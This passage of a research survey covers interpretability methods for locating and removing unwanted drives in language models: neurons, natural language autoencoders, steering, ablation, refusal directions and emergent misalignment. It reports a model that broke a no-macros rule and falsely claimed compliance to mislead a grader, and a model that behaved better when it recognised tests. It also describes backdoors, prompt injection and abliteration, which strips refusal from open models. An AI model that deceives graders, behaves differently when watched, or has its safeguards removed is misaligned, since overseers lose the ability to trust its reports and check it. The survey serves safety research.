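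Two other papers support parts of this case. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, so researchers can trace a model's computation through neurons directly. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up Cammarata's essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that were handling it, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

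*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its output can be consistent even when its triggers are not. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers alone make it look like a mix of software and scripture, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

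Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, and in the Gemma 3 family this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty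 times as many as the smallest. This leaves more neurons to interpret, though it does not make any single neuron harder to understand.

A description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may not hold in situations nobody has tried. People wanted to look inside models partly to foresee bad behaviour in such situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A drive like reward-seeking might show itself only on tasks where cheating is possible, so descriptions tested only on ordinary text could miss it.

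Even when features are readable, the connections between them may not be. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as contributing to several features depending on context, and they expect some weights to be misleading even with perfect features. Because all the features share a residual stream with limited capacity, two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful. An engineer who finds a large weight from a "grader" feature to a "delete the test" feature might be looking at such a connection.

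If Cammarata is right, the parts of a drive should be easier to interpret, but not necessarily easier to remove. Even a simple fact, such as who wrote a Gospel, depends on many neurons, and a drive that operates across many tasks probably depends on at least as many. Those neurons also have other uses, so switching off the "John" neuron to weaken a model's knowledge of the Bible could also weaken its knowledge of password crackers.

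### Translating activations into text

With neurons and features, somebody still has to work out what each unit means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce a written description directly. Two further copies of the model under study do the work. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

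$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text from which another network can rebuild the activation must contain much of what the activation encodes.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, after which the text explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80% and makes the writing worse, though still readable.

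In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in its code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the translated activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it.

The method also did better than sparse autoencoders on the model organism with the 47 biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor using the tool found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the organism's training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. Descriptions from autoencoders trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases, so an engineer who searched only that later layer would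 have missed the motive.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, a verbalizer's description included a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input, because nobody has ground truth for a model's reasoning. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not encode, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase. A description may therefore identify a drive without showing where it is represented, which is a serious gap for anyone planning to remove it.

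The method also needs about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which makes it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes need only a dot product for each activation and could run continuously.

### Two teams lower their sights

Researchers built many of these tools with the larger aim of explaining a network's mechanisms completely. An engineer with such an explanation could look up where a drive is represented and what else depends on it. Two of the largest teams working towards that goal have since changed direction.

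Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach". They also criticise how they had measured progress. For sparse autoencoders, they had tracked how accurately and sparsely the features rebuilt activations, without knowing how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. They now favour tasks with a measurable result that bears on safety. They do not rule out reaching the larger goal with more time, and they do not want everyone to abandon it. One commenter on their post objected that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin.

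Anthropic's team followed a year later, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. The need has also become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

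For now, investigators may not examine a model's internals even after a serious incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined its activations. Henry says this is partly because the tools are immature, and quotes the DeepMind team's own judgement that most of them "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

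### From reading to controlling

An engineer can try to remove a drive by intervening on a direction without understanding the rest of the network. But a direction that reveals a trait may not influence it. The network might represent what it has done even if that representation didn't affect the decision.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a likely example. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translated activations contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, which seems to count against a plan to deceive. A separate causal analysis indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. Removing the "deception" signal at the answer would probably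 not have changed the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers found a signal that affected behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the text translation of the model's activations to describe a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This changed the model's information about what would be rewarded without changing any drive to pursue reward. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

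Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, yet steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The best detector is therefore not necessarily the best place to intervene. In one study of models with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour), the direction found by a probe did not work for controlling the behaviour.

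Part of the difficulty may be finding the right layer. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, its activations at the end of the first line, translated into text, showed a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the plan to "mouse" in that text and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. This worked about half the time. Replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer in which earlier work had located the planning.

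## Steering and ablation while the model runs

Steering or ablating a candidate direction shows how much of the trait depends on it and what else depends on it.

### Two operations on an activation

Steering changes the activations $h$ to $h + a\,r$, where $r$ is the trait's unit direction and $a$ is a constant. This shifts the component along $r$, $r \cdot h$, by $a$ on every input. Ablation changes $h$ to $h - (r \cdot h)\,r$, which sets that component to zero, so the size of the shift depends on the input.

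Suppose the component along a cheating direction averages 2 on ordinary inputs and 5 on inputs where the coding assistant cheats. Steering with $a = -3$ brings the cheating inputs down to 2, but it also pushes ordinary inputs down to −1, a value that later layers may rarely have received in training. Ablation sets both to 0. Zero sounds neutral, but the later layers learned to work with ordinary inputs at around 2, so ablation disturbs those inputs even though they had nothing to remove. A centred version avoids this by moving every input to the ordinary average $m$ instead of to zero:

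$$h' = h - (r \cdot h - m)\,r$$

The table gives the average component along $r$ in each case, with $m = 2$.

| Intervention | Ordinary inputs | Cheating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Steering with $a = -3$ | −1 | 2 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Centred ablation | 2 | 2 |

Centring preserves only the average value across ordinary inputs. An ordinary input at 1 and another at 3 both end up at 2. If the gap between them carried information that later layers use, such as how difficult the task is, that information is lost. Steering keeps the gap because it shifts both inputs equally.

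Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that real models can be further off centre than this example. They studied refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, in eight open models with up to 9 billion weights. They ablated only at the last layer, where they could calculate the effect on the next token exactly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the component along the refusal direction, as a fraction of the activation's length, averaged 0.32 on harmful requests and −0.28 on harmless ones. Setting this component to zero therefore moved the activations for harmless requests almost as far as those for harmful ones. After this ablation, the model still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and 44% of its answers to harmless requests changed substantially.

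The trouble is that last-layer activations share a large common vector, whatever the text is about. If a difference in means points partly along this vector, it picks up a component from every input. Dang and Ngo therefore correct the direction itself. With $\mu$ as the unit vector along the average harmless activation, they use

$$r_c = \frac{r - (r \cdot \mu)\,\mu}{\lVert r - (r \cdot \mu)\,\mu \rVert}$$

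Harmless requests averaged 0 along $r_c$, and harmful requests averaged 0.58. After ablating this direction in Llama-3.2-3B, only 19% of answers to harmful requests began with a refusal, and only 26% of answers to harmless requests changed substantially. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the original direction turned half of the answers into repetitive nonsense, while ablating the corrected direction did so for 1%.

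Dang and Ngo also tested the version that subtracts a fixed average $m$. It removed more refusals than the corrected direction on a few models. But on the three models where the refusal direction overlapped most with the common vector, the share of harmless answers it changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher. The strength of the common vector varies between inputs, and that variation still affects an ablation centred on a fixed average.

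### What overlap costs other concepts

Centring does nothing for a wanted concept whose direction overlaps with $r$. Let $w$ be the unit direction for such a concept, and let $c = r \cdot w$ be the cosine of the angle between the two. Ablation turns $w$ into $w - c\,r$, which has length

$$\lVert w - c\,r \rVert = \sqrt{1 - 2c^2 + c^2} = \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

Ablating $r$ leaves the concept $w$ with 0.95 of its length at $c = 0.3$ and 0.6 at $c = 0.8$. A later layer that still reads the concept along its old direction receives less, 0.91 of the original signal in the first case and 0.36 in the second, because $w \cdot (w - c\,r) = 1 - c^2$. If the cheating direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for "this task may be impossible", ablating it would leave about a third of the signal that normally leads the assistant to tell the user so.

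The engineer can protect $w$ by first subtracting from $r$ its component along $w$, just as Dang and Ngo subtract the common vector. Ablation then leaves the wanted concept intact, but it also leaves a piece of the trait's own vector with length $c$, which is most of that vector when the cosine is 0.8. Ablating a single direction can't remove all of one concept and spare all of the other unless the two are at right angles.

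These figures describe activations, and behaviour may not follow them closely, because later layers might amplify a weakened signal or might never have used it. The engineer still has to run the model to find out how its behaviour changes.

### How much of the target goes

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports one of the more carefully controlled tests. It examines how Llama-3.3-70B responds to requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as drafting an unkind message. On 42 of 100 such requests, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute a direction, the difference in mean activations at layer 40 of 80 just before the model began its answer, and tested it on the other half.

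Steering along this direction changed the derail rate smoothly. With no steering, the model derailed on 40% of the test requests. Multipliers of −3, −6 and −12 lowered the rate to 16%, 4% and 0%, while 3, 6 and 12 raised it to 50%, 60% and 86%. Activations at that layer typically had a length of about 12, so the strongest steering was about as large as a typical activation, yet the answers stayed fluent.

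Jalal-Kamali ablated the component at all 80 layers, because later layers could restore it after a removal at a single layer. Derails fell from 21 to 9 of 50 answers, and from 23 to 5 of 50 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derails, respectively. The random ablations changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers in each half but hardly affected whether the model asked a question.

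Most, but not all, of the behaviour therefore depended on this direction. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, while steering can push it below zero, which may be why steering at −12 eliminated derails and ablation did not. Strong enough steering can overwhelm the other causes of the behaviour without removing them.

It is also unclear exactly what the direction represents. Jalal-Kamali also trained a probe on a model with only a billion weights, which had not written any of the answers. This probe predicted the large model's derails with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe on the large model itself scored 0.87. The small model's probe could predict derails because the requests that led to them were more ambiguous. Part of the direction may therefore represent the ambiguity of the request. Ablating the direction could stop the questions by hiding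 that ambiguity from the model, as the subtraction in the maze network hid the cheese.

Dang and Ngo's method worked much less well on emotions. They ablated directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear in all eight models, but exact ablation changed the emotion a judge perceived in the text by only 2.9 points on average. At three times that strength, their method removed 60% of the emotion's words, but the judged emotion fell by only 19 points. More than half of the answers to unrelated harmless requests also changed substantially.

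Counting words can be a misleading way to test whether ablation has removed anger. The anger direction most influenced closing quotation marks, because angry characters in the stories shout. Ablating the direction moved the anger from the dialogue into the narration, so an engineer who counted only shouted lines would have wrongly concluded that the anger was gone.

Dang and Ngo's explanation is that a few tokens determine whether a model refuses, while an emotion is spread across a whole text. At the last layer, ablation raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers others, in proportion to the component along the direction. This can change whether the answer begins with "I can't" or "Here is". They calculated that ablating refusal would change the first token of the model's answer on 70% to 97% of harmful requests, depending on the model, while ablating an emotion would change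 it on only 5% to 15% of the corresponding prompts.

Even refusal can extend beyond the opening words. In Gemma-2-9B, the corrected ablation removed the initial refusal, but 116 of 240 answers then drifted into explaining why the topic was harmful. Ablating a second direction, fitted to this drift, did not help. Intervening at an earlier layer might have worked better for both the drift and the emotions, since the model has already done most of its computation for the next token by the last layer. The clear result for Llama's clarifying questions came from intervening at every layer.

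Backdoors have proved even harder to remove. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch them off by steering in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They did this because more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face are advertised as having had their refusal direction removed, and a user who downloads one cannot easily tell whether the uploader has also added something.

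The team steered models along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting backdoored models. This switched off backdoors no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but this requires knowing the trigger, and a user who knew it would have little need for steering.

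Recovering an unknown trigger is a separate research problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad action but not what triggers it. They trained steering vectors that produced the action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with sparse-autoencoder features to guess what the trigger meant. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark on which some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A drive is easier to work on if the behaviour appears often enough for an engineer to collect examples, but one that appears only in rare circumstances poses much the same difficulty as a backdoor.

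### Steering against a sense of being tested

Anthropic has used steering on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a different purpose. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in the company's tests for misaligned behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes this to the model being far better than earlier ones at recognising a test.

The model's activations supported this. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. These features were active when the model read emails that researchers had designed to tempt it into blackmail.

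Anthropic's researchers steered against some of these features. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how they also used directions from contrasting prompts, such as one that presented a scenario as fiction and another that presented it as real. Nanda gives the simplest version, which subtracts the activations on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from those on a prompt like "you're in a test" and steers against the difference. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8%, and that the steering only "partially" solved the problem.

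This intervention changed how the model interpreted its situation rather than removing a drive. It showed how the model behaves when it is less certain that it is being tested. Engineers could use the same technique to check whether an attempted removal still holds when the model detects no sign of a test.

The 8% figure is hard to interpret. If the steering only partly suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the true rate in ordinary use could be higher. It could also be lower, because steering strong enough to disrupt the model might itself cause some bad behaviour. Comparing the result with steering along random directions at the same strength, as Jalal-Kamali did for ablation, helps to separate this disruption from a real effect of hiding the test.

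*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) later tried the same approach on six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. It builds its direction from pairs of prompts that announce either a real user or an AI evaluator. The need for such tools has probably grown. Anthropic found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

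### Side effects far from the target

"Abliteration" edits a model's weights so that its layers no longer write along the refusal direction. The edit is permanent, but it affects the activations in nearly the same way as ablating the direction at every layer on every run, so the side effects are likely to be similar. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, measured something unrelated to refusal to check whether the edit is as surgical as people who remove refusal from open models often say.

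The experiment compared two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with their abliterated versions. Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. Fafuła used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and sampled five answers per company each week, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The original models never refused the task, so if the edit had affected only refusal, the answers should have stayed the same.

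The edited Gemma bet on a price rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting prices, so the increase did not come from better use of the evidence.

Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.6 or below rose from 16% to 30%. The edited Qwen also chose longer time horizons more often. It chose a one-week horizon about 55% of the time, compared with about 95% for the original.

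Each model also had to write a sentence arguing against its own decision. In these sentences, both edited models used more words like "although" and fewer words expressing doubt. Qwen's rate of doubt words fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per hundred words. Gemma used fewer doubt words even though it reported slightly less confidence, so a model's stated doubts can evidently change separately from its stated confidence.

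Routine checks would have missed nearly all of this. All the models' answers were in the required format, and the two versions of Qwen did equally well on Fafuła's other measures of following instructions. However, the edited Gemma was somewhat less specific about what would change its answer, giving a concrete price or level 85% of the time instead of 95%.

The rise in optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance and it held in both models. The findings about wording came from exploring the data afterwards. Fafuła also did not compare the edited models with one that had a random direction removed. Any edit might change the wording somewhat, as Jalal-Kamali's random ablations did, but there is no obvious reason why a random edit would make both models more optimistic. Both edited models came from the same uploader, so the method was constant,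 but it is unclear how far another person's edits would have the same effects.

Fafuła also almost reported a false side effect. The uploaded version of Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions in the first run. Fafuła noticed the problem by checking the formatted prompts token by token, then discarded the run and repeated it with the correct template.

Dang and Ngo also found that a model's written answers can change greatly while its scores on standard tests barely change. Their interventions changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.7 points, but the original refusal ablation substantially changed up to 88% of a model's answers to harmless requests. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick the right letter out of four, which it can still do after an intervention has altered most of its prose. Harabor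 and colleagues likewise warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage from steering.

Many of the changed answers were no worse. When Dang and Ngo had another model compare answers from before and after the intervention, its comparisons showed no strong preference in 23 of 24 combinations of model and method. Fafuła's results fit this pattern, since an optimistic investor is not necessarily a less capable one. Testing only whether a model has become worse would therefore miss changes in its other dispositions.

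Safety scores can fail to reveal even severe damage from ablation. Dang and Ngo ran two standard safety classifiers on answers from Gemma-2-9B that ablation had reduced to repetition. One rated 1.7% of them harmful and the other 98.3%. Depending on the classifier, the same broken model could appear to refuse almost everything or almost nothing.

### Sparing a neighbouring trait

Some removals have been much more selective. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how models adjust their recommendations to hints about who the user is. For example, a user who mentions celebrating Kwanzaa might get a different list of films. The researchers generated conversations containing hints about race, gender or age, along with matched conversations without them, all ending with a request for five films. Another model then labelled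 the films that fitted a stereotype of the group.

The direction for each trait was the average difference in activations between the conversations with hints and the neutral ones. In conversations that hinted at two traits, the researchers first subtracted the part of one direction that lay along the other, then ablated what remained.

The cleanest result came from Mistral-7B, in conversations that hinted at both race and gender. Ablating the gender direction reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 16.9 percentage points, while the share of race-stereotyped films rose by only 0.4 points.

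That was one of 18 settings across three models. The targeted share fell significantly in seven settings, and in three of those the other trait stayed the same. In Qwen3-8B, the shares of race-stereotyped and age-stereotyped films both fell, by 13.0 and 10.4 points. In Mistral, ablating the age direction cut the share of age-stereotyped films by 2.4 points but raised the share of gender-stereotyped films by 2.7.

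The researchers also went beyond exact ablation, subtracting up to five times the component. At that strength, a component of 5 becomes −20, which is closer to reversing the component than removing it. For each setting, they report the strength that reduced the targeted films most. General knowledge declined little, with MMLU scores falling by at most 0.6 points at exact ablation and 2.8 at full strength.

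Even the clean cases were clean only when measured by the number of stereotyped films. When Yan and colleagues compared the plots of the recommended films, they found that the ablation had moved the recommendations away from what the model suggested for either trait alone, a change that the labels did not capture. They did not check whether a probe could still read the user's gender from the activations after the ablation, so the model may still have encoded that information without using it.

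### Why some cases are cleaner than others

Low overlap between directions helps, as the calculation above suggests, but it is not enough. Yan and colleagues removed the overlap in every setting, and most settings still failed to give a selective result. This may be because later layers do not simply add the signals for different traits, so that two traits at right angles in the activations can still affect each other in the output. They found that when a conversation hinted at two traits, the model's internal signal was roughly the sum of the signals for each trait alone, but its recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes.

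How well ablation works also depends on how concentrated the decision is. Ablation did comparatively well on refusal and clarifying questions, which are largely determined as the model begins to answer, and on film recommendations, which take only a few tokens. It did badly on emotional tone, which a writer can convey in many ways.

Engineers can sometimes limit an intervention to the places where the trait arises. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) did this for prompt injection, an attack in which an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page or file as though they came from its user. Russinovich derived directions from pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, and kept a direction only if it passed preset tests of its effect on behaviour and on the model's abilities. While the agent runs, the method subtracts the direction from the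 model's activations at tokens returned by a tool, but not at the user's own words.

Across five open models, attack success rates fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The agents kept 93–100% of their usefulness on legitimate tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. Among the defences Russinovich measured on capable models, those that stopped more attacks either reduced this usefulness by at least 22% or required fine-tuning.

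The method worked less well against a subtler attack, in which the agent does what its user asked but takes one detail from the attacker, such as the address for a payment. The agent resisted only 13 of 18 such attempts. As it wrote that detail, a probe could detect the decision in its activations, but none of the steering Russinovich tried removed it. A single direction can therefore largely block one vulnerability in an agent without blocking a closely related one.

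The difference between clean and messy cases may be partly due to what researchers tested. Yan and colleagues mainly checked one neighbouring trait and general knowledge. Fafuła tested investment decisions, which have little to do with refusal, and found changes there. Nobody has checked whether removing Mistral's gender direction would also affect its investment decisions, for example by making it more optimistic about Polish shares.

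A drive such as reward-seeking has few of the features that made these removals clean. It can influence a model's plans, code and promises over thousands of tokens, so it probably resembles an emotion more than a refusal. Its direction may also overlap with directions for useful abilities, such as understanding instructions or persisting with a hard problem.

An engineer could try to limit the damage by steering only when a probe detects that the assistant is about to cheat, but then any case the probe misses will go unsteered. Russinovich avoided this problem because software can mark exactly which tokens came from a tool. There is no such marker for the tokens on which an assistant's drive to score well becomes active.

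## How many directions carry one disposition

Ablating a direction removes a disposition only if nothing else in the network can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly for refusal and for emergent misalignment. In both cases, an early result suggested that a single direction carried the disposition, and later experiments complicated that finding.

### From one refusal direction to a cone

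In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found a direction in each that was sufficient for refusal and necessary for it. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They chose each direction from many candidates at different layers and token positions by scoring how well each candidate produced both effects. This search finds the best candidate but does not rule out others that would also work.

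Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others. They started from a random vector and let a training algorithm adjust it until adding it caused refusal, ablating it prevented refusal, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

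$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

apart from zero. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The coefficients cannot be negative, because $-b_i$ would push against refusal.

The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 random directions from each cone. The weakest directions performed worse in cones with more dimensions, but the drop was smaller in larger models.

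A cone does not prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusal, because all the cone's directions might act on the same later component, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, which compute their output from the altered activations. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

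Several refusal directions met this standard, though each new one controlled refusal less well than those before it. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, with diminishing returns after the fourth. Ablating several ordinary difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, but it does not show how many there are. The algorithm trained every direction towards the same target answers, so it may have missed mechanisms that those answers do not involve.

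### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others arose when a request was too incomplete to answer, needed an ability the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

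Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and at full strength most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

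Ablation gave more varied results. On a pooled test set of harmful requests, the best of the 11 directions stopped 14% of Gemma's refusals, 39% of Llama's and 74% of Qwen's. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively.

A simple model explains why a mixture can do better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part $u_i$ specific to one kind of refusal, all of equal length and at right angles. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, which is in the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Each has a squared cosine of 1/2 with $s$, so ablating it leaves half of the shared signal. Averaging all 11 directions dilutes the specific parts and raises the squared cosine with $s$ to

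$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{11}} = \frac{11}{12}$$

Ablating the average therefore leaves only a twelfth of the shared signal. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a similar structure, in which many kinds of refusal share a small core of features and a long tail of other features appears in only one or a few kinds.

Their results are not entirely consistent. In another test, ablating the main safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds but left 30% to 50% of the refusals in several other categories. In the pooled test, ablating the same direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Both tests suggest that a direction found from one kind of refusal misses much of the rest, but they differ on how much ablating the safety direction reduces safety refusals.

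In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions an intervention needs. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves with each added direction up to $t$ and then levels off, for both steering and ablation. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One was enough for refusals that came from safety training, but five were too few for refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything. Ablating all five did little in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

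In the harder setting, the model refused because it had been told to. Suppressing those refusals meant overriding its tendency to follow instructions, which plausibly involves much more of the network. The result still matters for removal, because two refusals with nearly identical wording can have different causes, and the direction that controlled safety refusals had little effect on the instructed ones.

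Ablating one direction is enough to stop safety refusals, even though several independent directions exist. The explanation depends on how the network combines them. If refusal requires several signals at once, removing any one of them stops it. If any one signal is enough to produce refusal, an engineer has to remove them all. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that refusal mostly requires several signals at once. But Wollschläger and colleagues eliminated additional refusals by ablating several directions together, which suggests that some refusals need only one of several signals.

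When a disposition depends on several steps in sequence, blocking one can leave the others intact. *Minionese* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The last step can also depend on a single feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction into sparse-autoencoder features and finds that only one of them causes refusal, by writing its first token. The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, so refusal may be unusually easy to control.

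The refusal direction can also depend on the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares directions at layer 30 of a model. The Belarusian direction lay close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Bashkir's refusal signal was strongest at around layers 35 to 40. An engineer who checked a removal only in English, or only at layer 30, could easily miss the Bashkir signal.

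### Whether misalignment directions transfer

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to advocate enslaving humans. Emergent misalignment resembles an unwanted drive more than refusal does, because nobody intended it and it can affect answers on almost any subject.

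In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues claimed that models with emergent misalignment converge on one direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the directions from models trained on different bad datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. If this held generally, engineers could find the direction in one model and use it to correct others. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that every model in that comparison was lightly fine-tuned from the same released model.

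Li and colleagues suspected that the agreement also depended on the datasets, which all contained bad advice in ordinary conversation. They extracted directions from models trained on other material and compared the directions across all layers.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
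| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | +0.80 |
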